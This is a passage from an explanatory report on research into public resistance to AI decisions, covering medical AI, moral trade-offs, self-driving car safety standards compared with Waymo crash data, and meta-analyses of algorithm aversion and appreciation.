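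A dispute over similar experiments shows how easily people can misread such results. In 2019, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge reported ten experiments on resistance to medical AI. In three of them, participants compared a human provider with a second provider, either a human or a computer, for skin cancer screening, emergency triage or fitting a pacemaker. Scores above 4 on a seven-point scale meant they preferred the second provider. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that participants preferred the computer when it was more accurate than the human. Its average scores were between 4.64 and 5.25 when it was slightly more accurate, and between 5.48 and 5.97 when it was much more accurate.

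Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never claimed people always refuse AI. People preferred a better machine less strongly than they preferred a better human, so they still saw being a machine as a drawback, but enough accuracy could outweigh it. In another of the experiments, participants chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy and price. Longoni and colleagues concluded that whether the provider was human mattered most, with accuracy a close second, even though accuracy varied only between 81% and 87%. The two teams largely agree about the data but disagree about whether "resistance" should mean refusing the machine or merely valuing it less.

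Many poll questions about AI are separate evaluations. A respondent who hears only that software would decide on parole can imagine a careful, humane parole board as the alternative. A question that states how well humans do, as the Quinnipiac question about scans partly did, makes it harder to overlook what people would lose by refusing the software. But joint evaluation isn't the true measure of opinion, because people can't always compare the options in real life. A patient choosing between two clinics does compare them, but a prisoner who learns that software refused their parole probably never sees what a human board would have decided. To predict reactions, pollsters should use whichever format resembles the situation.

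Side-by-side questions can also create preferences that people don't otherwise have. The Moral Machine, a large online experiment, had people choose whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash, and their choices suggested they wanted cars to spare the young over the old and the rich over the poor. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, used a revised method and concluded that this apparent preference for unequal treatment came from how the experiment posed the dilemmas. Polls that offer only "AI" or "human" carry a similar risk, since many people choose both when that option is offered.

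### Distrust of cost-benefit reasoning

People may object more to how they think a machine makes decisions than to what it lacks. In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) argue that people expect algorithms to maximise a measurable outcome, and dislike this approach when a decision has moral weight. In their first study, 707 people considered one of seven decisions by a health insurer, such as whom to send advertisements or which prescriptions to cover. For every decision, participants thought an algorithm was more likely than an employee to weigh only measurable costs and benefits.

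In another study, people imagined being customers of an insurer that started using an algorithm, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to leave. The average was 1.81 if the algorithm chose who got advertisements and 3.38 if it chose which prescriptions to cover. Across seven decisions, the more people connected a decision with right and wrong, the more they wanted to leave (a correlation of .93). Dietvorst and Bartels note that earlier work, including Bigman and Gray's, had not varied how much a decision involved morality. Bigman and Gray admit this too, so their results could reflect a dislike of machines making any decision.

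The most useful test varied the method of deciding separately from the decider. About 1,500 people read that either a new employee or an algorithm would decide which prescriptions to cover. Half of them also read that the insurer would train this decider to maximise measurable outcomes. These were their average intentions to leave:

| | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
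| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Training made the employee much less popular but hardly affected the algorithm's popularity, presumably because people already expected an algorithm to maximise. The gap in popularity fell from 0.81 to 0.42, so distrust of maximising could account for about half of it. This may be an overestimate for hospitals. When an insurer weighs the "costs and benefits" of a medicine, customers may suspect that it wants to save money, and object to greed rather than to calculation. A surgeon who weighs a patient's chance of walking against the chance of dying also calculates, but for the patient's sake.

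Myers and Everett (2025) removed the profit motive in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. They gave 1,008 people in the UK dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In one, poisonous gas is flowing into a hospital room with several patients, and someone could redirect it into a room with only one person. A human or AI adviser either recommended the sacrifice for the greater good, as a utilitarian would, or rejected it because killing is wrong.

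Participants trusted AI advisers less than human advisers overall, and the size of the difference did not depend significantly on whether the adviser recommended the sacrifice, although the test came close (*p* = .059). This suggests that people don't distrust AI only for being calculating, because an AI that refused to kill should then have earned as much trust as a human who did the same. When participants' own agreement with the advice was held constant, they placed less trust in advisers who made the calculating choice and recommended the sacrifice, whether human or AI.

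Defenders of the theory can reply that one principled answer doesn't prove that an AI has principles, and that people still suspect it of calculating and expect it to do so next time. People who agreed with the AI were less confident that they would agree with it on a different moral problem than people who agreed with a human were. They seem to have treated good advice from a machine as more of a fluke. The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because no single answer from the AI could count against the theory.

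### The fear of being treated as an average case

Patients may also worry that software will overlook whatever is unusual about them. Longoni and colleagues call this uniqueness neglect. In their 2019 experiments, people still preferred a human provider to an AI after reading that the two were equally accurate. The preference disappeared when the AI tailored its care to each patient, when a doctor oversaw its decisions, or when the patient was somebody else.

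These experiments are better evidence than ratings of mind because the researchers changed the feature they thought mattered. Participants had read that the two providers were equally accurate, though calling care personalised could make it sound more accurate. They may have accepted the stated accuracy as an average but doubted that it applied to them. Someone can believe that software is right about 90 patients in 100 and still fear being one of the other 10. They would have the same reason to fear an equally accurate doctor's mistakes, unless they thought the doctor would notice what made them different.

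Other findings fit this account. Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now* reports that people in the Michigan survey of 3,000 adults were more likely to favour an AI trained on representative, high-quality data. Such data might reassure patients who fear that they are unlike the people in it, although they could also take it as a general sign of quality.

But uniqueness neglect doesn't easily explain how people reacted to Jason's case. The people who judged his operation had never met him, and in Longoni and colleagues' experiments, resistance disappeared when the patient was somebody else. Based on that result, they should not have minded HealthComp deciding. One difference is that Jason was a named child who might die, which may have made him seem unique. Another is that Bigman and Gray asked what is permissible, while Longoni and colleagues studied which care people would use.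 Uniqueness neglect is therefore a good explanation of why patients avoid AI for their own care, but a poor explanation of why people think it wrong for a machine to decide about a stranger.

### Nobody to blame

People may also object that nobody will be held responsible for a machine's mistakes, which would fit Eriksson and colleagues' finding about accountability. If so, the objection should be strongest when a decision turns out badly, because that is the only time people want someone to blame.

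The evidence for this is thin. In the missile study that varied the outcome, the difference between the colonel and the computer was not significantly larger after the failure. In the surgery study, the difference was 0.18 points larger when Jason died than when he recovered, but the change in wording may explain that. For more ordinary decisions, the pattern can even reverse. *Thumbs Up or Down* reports eleven studies of how people react when a company accepts or rejects them, for example after an application. People were less pleased with an acceptance if it came from an algorithm, but who decided mattered less for rejections. The proposed explanation is that people find it easier to take credit for a favourable decision when a human makes it.

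People might still want accountability before they know how a decision will turn out, just as passengers want a pilot to hold a licence even on flights that land safely. They would then object to the machine's decision whether or not the operation succeeded. None of these experiments tested this by telling some participants that the hospital would answer for HealthComp's mistakes, so the blame explanation has hardly been tested fairly.

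When a person follows a machine's advice, others do blame that person. Myers and Everett's participants would blame people more for following an AI adviser than for following a human who gave the same advice. So a doctor who follows HealthComp might get more blame if the patient dies. Patients could then hold somebody responsible, but the extra blame would also give doctors a reason to ignore the software when it is right.

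People may also demand explanations from machines that they don't demand from doctors. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that people are reluctant to use medical AI partly because it seems like a black box and partly because they wrongly think they understand how doctors decide. Asking a surgeon to explain a decision step by step might reduce some of the difference by making the surgeon seem more mysterious.

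### Newer AI and other countries

In 2018, participants had to imagine a "statistics-based computer system". Many people have since used chatbots that discuss grief and guilt fluently, which may have changed what they think a machine can do. People often rate language models' answers to moral dilemmas as more virtuous and trustworthy than human answers, according to PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*. Landes, Francis and Everett report in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026) that people defer to such advice to some extent. These findings don't contradict Bigman and Gray's, because the chatbots only gave advice, which leaves the decision with the user, as HealthComp's advice left it with Dr Jones.

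Sounding emotional doesn't seem to be enough for newer systems either. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes research in which trust in a text chatbot depended less on whether it sounded warm or cold than on whether its way of communicating suited the situation. This may help explain why HealthComp's emotional voice achieved so little. People may not want to hear about the feelings of whoever is deciding on a child's operation.

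The British results suggest that distrust of machines in moral matters isn't limited to North America, and Chinese research has found something similar. *More AI, Less Care-Seeking*, a national survey experiment from 2026, varied how much family doctors used AI. People's willingness to seek care stayed fairly stable while AI played a small part, then dropped sharply once it became the main decision-maker. The drop was smaller, but still present, when the AI was described as a specialised medical model.

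Other Chinese research is more mixed. Hedrih (2023) reports in *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* that participants judged AI decisions more immoral than identical human decisions in some situations but not in others. None of these later studies repeated Jason's story with a current language model making the decision. The finding that people want a human to decide has therefore held up better than any particular number from 2018 or the claim that people object because machines lack minds.

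### What dread and control can explain

Perceived control fits the driving study best, since a human driver can prevent a crash by being careful and a passenger in a self-driving car can't. But it can't explain the parole or surgery results, because a prisoner has no more control over a committee than over a computer, and neither Jason nor his parents had any say in whether to operate. Yet the difference between machine and human was about as large for parole (1.62) as for driving (1.53).

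A broader idea of control fits more of the evidence. People may want some human to be able to stop the machine, even if that human isn't the patient. This would explain why 96 of 100 people wanted the doctor to make the decision, and why Chinese patients were less willing to seek care when AI took over. But people may also want a decider who can feel, who will notice what is unusual about a patient, or who can take the blame. Any of these would explain the same results, because a doctor with the final say provides all of them as well as control.

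Jason faced the same surgery whoever decided on it, so dread can explain the difference only if people dread the machine itself. This has some support, since describing AI as autonomous makes it seem more threatening, but none of these experiments measured dread on the psychometric scales. High stakes alone don't seem to produce dread. In one of Dietvorst and Bartels's studies, 405 people said whether they would prefer a human or an equally accurate algorithm to make decisions ranging from who gets coupons to whom a helicopter rescues from a flood. The more moral weight they saw in a decision, the more they preferred the human. The decision's importance added little once the researchers accounted for moral weight.

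HealthComp's higher success rate persuaded most people who compared it with Dr Jones but made no significant difference to people who judged it alone. Neither dread nor control explains this, because the machine was just as frightening and the patient had just as little control in both experiments.

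## How much safer than a person must a machine be?

Most people chose HealthComp over Dr Jones when it failed in 5 of 100 cases and the doctor failed in 25. Bigman and Gray didn't try smaller advantages, so their result doesn't show how much better a machine has to be before people choose it. Researchers have studied this question most closely for self-driving cars, where they can compare the safety people demand with the cars' actual crashes.

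### Turning answers into a ratio

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China and estimated that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. In the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers called this single survey "not conclusive" and said they expected to repeat it in more countries. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) added 549 people from South Korea.

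Interviewers approached people in places such as parks and shopping malls and randomly assigned each person a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving cars. Participants first read statistics on road deaths, including their own country's. They then rated eight death rates, from one death a year for every 1,000 people to one for every 10 million, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance. They never asked anyone directly how many times safer a self-driving car should be.

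For each group, they plotted the share of people who accepted a death rate against the rate itself, and fitted a logarithmic curve. These are the Korean curves, where *r* is the yearly risk of death per person:

**human-driven: share accepting = −0.121 ln(*r*) − 0.891**

**self-driving: share accepting = −0.096 ln(*r*) − 0.752**

The researchers then calculated the death rate that a given share of people would accept. Half of the Koreans accepted 10 deaths per million people from human drivers but only 2.2 per million from self-driving cars, a ratio of about 4.5 (4.6 using unrounded figures).

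The ratio depends on how many people have to agree:

| Share accepting | Korea: human-driven, deaths per million | Korea: self-driving, deaths per million | Korea: ratio | China: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53 | 18 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 10 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 0.28 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.098 | 8.7 | 6.4 |

Liu and colleagues averaged the ratios for six levels of public acceptance between 30% and 80%, which gave 5.5 for Korea and 4.7 for China. "Four to five times" is therefore a loose summary. A government that wanted 80% of Koreans to accept self-driving cars would need a much higher ratio than one that wanted 50%. The average ratios were lower for crashes that injure someone (4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in China) and for crashes that only damage property (3.5 in both).

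A large ratio doesn't necessarily mean that people strongly distrust machines. At 10 deaths per million, acceptance on the curves is 50% for human drivers and about 35% for self-driving cars. Making self-driving cars ten times safer raises acceptance by only about 22 points, so closing even that 15-point gap takes a big improvement in safety. In China, the gap was only about 10 points, yet the ratio was still 4.3, because people's answers depended even less on the death rate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many people struggle with very small numbers. If participants had paid more attention to the difference between one death in 100,000 and one in a million, the same distrust would have produced a smaller ratio.

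The survey also used separate evaluation, so nobody judged both kinds of car. When people in the medical experiments compared a human provider with a computer, they preferred the computer even if it was only slightly more accurate. A direct comparison of cars might therefore produce a ratio well below four. The self-driving group also read that such cars would provide daily transport in the future, so some may have expected any future car to be safer, even one driven by a person.

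### Most people call today's roads unacceptable

South Korea's actual death rate was 85 per million people, 8.5 times the rate that half of the sample called acceptable for human drivers. According to the fitted curve, only about 24% of Koreans would accept that rate. In China, the actual rate was 188 per million, about 90 times what half of the sample accepted. Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents similarly wanted ordinary cars to be 7.9 times safer.

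Yet most people in these countries still travel by road. Liu and colleagues argue that people who want the benefits of cars have to tolerate more risk than they call acceptable. The acceptable rates from the survey are a poor basis for legal limits, because a government that applied them consistently would have to ban human drivers.

The ratio might still be accurate, but only if people understate what they would tolerate by the same factor for both kinds of car. Koreans tolerate at least 8.5 times the rate that half of them accept for human drivers. If they would tolerate 8.5 times their stated rate for self-driving cars too, the ratio is still about 4.5. If they would tolerate 17 times their stated rate once the cars became useful to them, the ratio falls to about 2.3. Nobody can tell which is right from a survey about cars the participants had never used.

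How much safer a machine must be also depends on which human record it is compared with. A self-driving car safe enough for half the Korean respondents would be 4.5 times as safe as the human driving they called acceptable, but about 38 times as safe as the actual driving on their roads. For China, the figure relative to actual driving is 376. Liu and colleagues treat four to five times as safe as the minimum people would tolerate, and dozens to hundreds of times as safe as what they would broadly accept. Quoting either figure without its baseline could badly misrepresent the survey.

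### Fear and trust in a taxi

Liu and colleagues also tested whether dread explains the demand for extra safety. They asked 292 students in China and 273 in South Korea to imagine taking a taxi. The taxi was either human-driven or self-driving, and in both cases was as safe as the average human driver. Students rated from 1 to 10 how much fear and dread they would feel, how much they trusted the driving, and how acceptable they found the risk. The Koreans also rated how willing they were to ride. Another 120 Koreans later judged a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe.

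| Korean students' average rating | Human driver | Self-driving, equally safe | Self-driving, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 3.45 | 6.44 | 5.36 |
| Trust in the driving | 6.19 | 5.14 | 6.02 |
| Acceptability of the risk | 4.57 | 4.01 | 4.61 |
| Willingness to ride | 6.12 | 4.64 | 5.58 |

At equal safety, students feared a self-driving taxi much more than a human-driven one, trusted it less and found its risk less acceptable. Mediation analysis suggested that lower trust, not greater fear, explained the lower acceptance. In China, students rated the self-driving taxi's risk 0.73 points less acceptable, and lower trust accounted for 0.48 of those points. Greater fear accounted for none of the difference, since its estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

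The Korean results were in the same direction but much less precise. Lower trust accounted for 0.22 of the 0.56-point difference and fear for 0.09, but the margin of error for fear was so wide that its true contribution could have been anywhere from nothing to nearly the whole difference, so the Chinese study is better evidence against fear as an explanation.

Fear mattered much more to whether students would get in. The Koreans were 1.48 points less willing to ride in the self-driving taxi, with fear accounting for 1.19 points and lower trust for 0.39. (These add up to slightly more than the total because the remaining effect was small and in the other direction.) A person can apparently judge a risk acceptable and still be too frightened to take it. Dread may therefore explain personal refusals, such as a patient rejecting a software decision about their own operation, better than it explains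 opinions about what society should allow.

Perceived control probably can't explain much of these results, because a taxi passenger isn't driving in either case. It may explain some of them, because students read that the self-driving taxi had no steering wheel or pedals and that passengers couldn't intervene, whereas a passenger can ask a human driver to slow down.

Lower trust may simply mean that students didn't believe the two taxis were equally safe. The question was how much they trusted the "driving performance", which is close to asking how likely the car was to crash. Few of them could have had experience of such a car, and a sentence in a questionnaire is weak evidence of safety. A student who doubted it would have good reason to demand a safety margin, even without disliking machines.

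When the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the human-driven one, students trusted it about as much and found its risk about as acceptable. Liu and colleagues take this as support for the four-to-five-times ratio. But they tested no safety level between equally safe and five times as safe, so a taxi that was twice as safe might have done just as well. The difference in willingness to ride was no longer statistically significant, but with samples this small, students could still have been about a point less willing to take the self-driving taxi. They were still clearly more afraid of it than of the human-driven one.

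### Drivers who think they are better than average

A car slightly safer than the average driver isn't attractive to someone who thinks they drive much better than average. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, so the typical respondent claimed to be about three times as safe as the average driver (1 ÷ 0.34). In a second survey, of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect.

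Some of the first group may have been right. Suppose nine drivers in ten each have one crash over some period, and the tenth, who drinks, has 11. The average is two crashes, so 90% of drivers are twice as safe as average. A sober driver in this group would need a car twice as safe as the average driver to match their own safety. The second survey is better evidence of overconfidence, because no more than half of drivers can be safer than the median driver.

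The first survey also asked respondents how safe a ride-sharing car would have to be for them to ride in it. Half were asked about a self-driving car, and half about a human driver whose safety record was available. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents. People who thought more highly of their own driving demanded more safety, whether from the car or the human driver.

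However, overconfidence doesn't seem to cause the demand for safer self-driving cars. In an experiment with 1,925 online workers, Shariff and colleagues told half of them about the better-than-average effect. These people then rated their own driving about 12 percentile points lower and demanded less safety from human drivers, but the safety they demanded from self-driving cars showed no statistically significant change. Perhaps cautious people both drive carefully and demand a lot of safety, or some people choose high numbers on any scale. Overconfidence also can't explain the taxi results, since the students' own driving skill made no difference to their safety as passengers.

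People would want some of the extra safety from any driver, human or machine. On average, people in the experiment wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human ride-sharing driver to be safer than 68%. Those figures are 29 and 18 points above the median driver, so people wanted about 60% as much extra safety from the human driver as from the car. The 11-point difference is evidence of algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better.

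A few people had the opposite preference. In the second survey, 19 respondents would ride in a self-driving car even if it was among the least safe 1% of drivers, while only one would accept a human driver that bad. Shariff and colleagues suggest these were enthusiasts who wanted to try the technology whatever its safety record.

### When the safety device causes the harm

People react especially badly when something meant to protect them hurts them instead, a response called betrayal aversion. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments on it by Koehler and Gershoff (2003). In one, participants awarded punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, to victims of a fire started by a smoke alarm than to victims of a fire started by a refrigerator.

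Betrayal aversion can lead people to choose the more dangerous option. In another experiment, participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. If both kinds of failure are equally harmful, participants nearly doubled their total risk, from 1.01% to 2%, to avoid a 0.01% chance of being harmed by the vaccine.

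Self-driving cars could provoke the same reaction, because manufacturers have promoted them as a way to prevent crashes. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a city and self-driving cars would kill 20. If five of those 20 died because the software made a mistake that no human would make, some people might care more about those five deaths than about the 80 lives saved. Making the cars safer would do little to satisfy those people unless it prevented all such deaths. Shariff and colleagues warn that promises of safety could worsen the public's reaction to crashes.

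This is a plausible extension of the experiments, but neither the experiments nor Liu and colleagues measured betrayal aversion towards cars. Passengers also trust taxi drivers to protect them, and could feel just as betrayed by one who drove drunk. Betrayal aversion would therefore explain a higher standard for machines only if people see self-driving cars as safety devices and human drivers as ordinary hazards.

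### How safe robotaxis are

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for these cars, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which makes the cars 5.6 times as safe on this measure.

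Waymo counts any crash that injured someone, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo took the human figure from police records and raised it to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without that adjustment, the ratio would be about 3.8. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive person can't assume that a robotaxi is 5.6 times as safe as they are.

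The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made an independent comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers about 50 million driverless miles in four of the cities between 2021 and 2024, although Waymo supplied the mileage. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody else can calculate their crash rates. The researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's cars had 1.28 per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, or 3.2 times as many, according to Smart Cities Dive. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 81% lower, which makes the human rate about 5.3 times as high.

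The result depends partly on the researchers' judgement, since they counted only 64 driverless Waymo crashes. If they had counted twice as many, the overall ratio would have been 1.6. The result also varied by city. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

These are the ratios people demanded, averaged over the different shares accepting, next to the ones Waymo's cars have achieved:

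| Outcome | Demanded in Korea | Demanded in China | Achieved, Waymo's figures | Achieved, IIHS figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 | – | 3.2 (all police-reportable crashes) |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 | Too few miles | Too few miles |

For injuries, Waymo's cars already exceed the average safety ratio that people in Korea and China demanded. The comparison is rough, because those people were thinking about deaths and injuries per person, while Waymo's record is based on crashes per mile in American cities. Still, it suggests that a machine could meet a ratio of four or five.

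Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American state highway safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting" the human record. The surveys do show that people hold machines to a higher standard, but most of the Korean and Chinese respondents didn't call the human record acceptable.

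There is no useful comparison yet for deaths, the outcome for which people demanded the highest ratio. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 37,000 people die on the roads, or roughly 1.2 for every 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have covered. A fleet 4.5 times as safe would be involved in 0.7 on average. Exactly one death would be unsurprising in either case, with a probability of about 14% for human drivers and 35% for the safer fleet. City streets differ from the national average, but the numbers would be small at any plausible rate. Waymo itself says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths.

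Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers would be expected to have. Its figures imply about three crashes instead of 58, a ratio of about 19. With only three crashes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 90. If the crashes that the cars can't avoid include a few deaths, the ratio could be much lower for deaths than for serious injuries.

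Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In November 2026, the American road safety regulator began examining whether a software update had stopped Waymo's cars from driving past school buses that were letting children on or off (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. Waymo had reported no collisions, so none of these incidents would appear in the crash figures, but a parent who saw one would have good reason to trust the cars less.

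## Do people act on the refusals they express?

People may exaggerate their refusals in a survey, where refusing an AI decision has no consequences for them. They may also understate them, since someone who approves of surgical software on a questionnaire hasn't had to face its decision as a patient. Behaviour is better evidence of what people will do, but it can be hard to interpret. Starr's accident records had this problem, because people take a risk for many reasons other than finding it acceptable.

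### Dropping an algorithm after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their pay. In the first of five experiments, 361 participants played a business school's admissions officer and predicted how real former students had performed, as a percentile of their class. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answers. Another watched the model make 15 predictions, a third saw both their own predictions and the model's, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

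The model was better than the participants, but not very good. Among people who saw both, its predictions were off by 23 percentiles on average and theirs by 27. The average participant would have earned $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves. Yet people who had watched the model were much less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat them. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

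Watching the model mainly made people less confident in it. The control group rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70. People who had watched only the model gave nearly equal ratings, 2.49 for the model and 2.60 for themselves. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human, so the model had to seem clearly better before they would rely on it.

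The effect was weaker when the model was much better than the participants. In two other experiments, people estimated how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and the model's errors were about half the size of theirs. The correlation between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model, calculated from the test results, was about .38 in the first experiment but only .12 and .15 in the airline experiments. The airline experiments also used different participants and smaller payments, so the model's larger advantage may not be the only reason the effect was weaker.

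Some of the refusals reflected people's confidence in themselves more than distrust of machines. Participants were more likely to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts rather than their own. In another experiment, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. They became more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often, although they were no less confident in the model. This could explain why a doctor rejects diagnostic software, but not why a patient does, since the patient wouldn't be making the diagnosis otherwise.

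### Taking an algorithm's advice

As Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*, people in Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who hadn't seen the model make mistakes, usually chose it over the human. Other researchers still often cite the experiments as proof that people dislike algorithms in general.

Logg and colleagues measured how far people change their minds when they receive advice. Their participants made an estimate, read some advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers calculated:

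**weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, then reads advice of 163 pounds and changes their answer to 152. Their weight on advice is 9 ÷ 20, or 0.45. Ignoring the advice would give 0, and adopting it completely would give 1.

In each of the first three experiments, everyone received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. These were the average weights:

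| Estimate | Advice labelled as from an algorithm | Advice labelled as from people |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much someone would like a potential date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list for the study of judgment and decision-making, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people's advice to get 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but it got about 0.11 less.

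None of these experiments let an algorithm make the final decision. A weight of 0.45 means that people moved less than halfway towards the advice, and they could have ignored it entirely. In a later experiment, 39 of 52 people chose advice from an algorithm over advice from another participant, who was presumably no better than they were at guessing weights. By contrast, a patient who prefers a surgeon to software is choosing an expert. Expertise also mattered in Fu and Hanaki's *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (2024), where students trying to spot AI-written news relied more on both ChatGPT and linguistic experts than on other students.

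The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on the algorithm less than other people did, and were less accurate as a result, so the people best qualified to supervise an algorithm will not necessarily use it best.

The two sets of experiments may disagree partly because they measured different things. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that in some studies people preferred algorithms until they learned how the forecasts had turned out, and then preferred humans. Studies of forecasts from a series of past values had found the opposite. The first kind of study usually asked people to choose a forecaster, while the second measured how much advice they took.

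Stated preferences can also have no effect on how people use advice. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023), people forecasting world events said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In a second study, participants preferred a combination of the two for both subjects. But none of these preferences affected how persuasive they found the advice. The advice's distance from their own first answer and the adviser's confidence mattered more. A hospital that asked its staff whether they trusted software's recommendations might therefore learn little about how often staff would follow them.

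### What hundreds of experiments show together

The meta-analysis *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) combined 943 results from 327 studies of how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms instead of human staff. Each result was expressed as a correlation, which was negative if people responded worse to the machine. The overall average was −.127. Averages for perceptions, opinions and intentions ranged from −.380 to −.074. Those for behaviour, such as choosing or buying something, ranged from −.038 to −.014 and did not differ significantly from zero.

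Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of machines but still buy from them as they would from people. This is the best evidence that people mostly don't act on the refusals they express, but it isn't strong. The reported *p*-values imply a margin of error of about .18 for the first behavioural average and .10 for the second, so the true value of the first could be as negative as the overall average, or more so. The meta-analysis also didn't compare what each customer said with what they did, and choices such as letting a robot make your coffee carry little risk.

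Other meta-analyses suggest the opposite. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, which covers decisions such as hiring and medical treatment as well as shopping, found AI more popular in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises research in which people rated AI and human advice about equally when they were bystanders, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. This preference was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. People may therefore hesitate to follow AI they say they like when the result matters to them, even though they may be happy to buy from AI they say they dislike.

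The type of task seems to matter more than whether researchers measure words or behaviour. For *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, coders rated how capable AI seemed at each task and how much the task required treating people as individuals. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting. The table shows the average preference for AI in standard deviations, excluding eight outliers. A negative number means people preferred a human.

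| | AI seems more capable | AI seems less capable |
|---|---|---|
| Little need to treat people as individuals | 0.27 | −0.47 |
| Strong need to treat people as individuals | −0.43 | −0.36 |

People preferred AI only when it seemed more capable and the task didn't need personal treatment. For tasks that did, greater capability apparently made no difference, which fits the fear that software will treat a patient as an average case. But the coders compared different tasks from different studies, so something else about those tasks could explain the pattern. Pezzo and Beckstead showed that people preferred a more accurate computer even for their own medical care, so the need for personal treatment doesn't always lead people to reject AI.

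The average aversion to AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average difference of 0.21 standard deviations in favour of humans. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person rating an AI gives a higher score than a random person rating a human about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance depends on the context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Aversion looks stronger in polls, where fewer than one in ten people would give AI the final say, perhaps because most experiments don't involve parole or surgery.

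### Asking a chatbot instead of a doctor

Health is the clearest case of people using AI while becoming less willing to have it used on them. In a January 2026 survey of 1,007 US adults commissioned by Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), 42% were open to AI as part of their care, compared with 52% in 2024. Yet 51% had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional.

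The two figures are less contradictory than they sound. The 42% of adults who were open to AI in their care could all be among the 51% who had relied on it for a health decision. In that case, only 9% of adults would have relied on AI for a health decision without being open to it in their care. The true share could be much larger, but the headline figures don't establish that.

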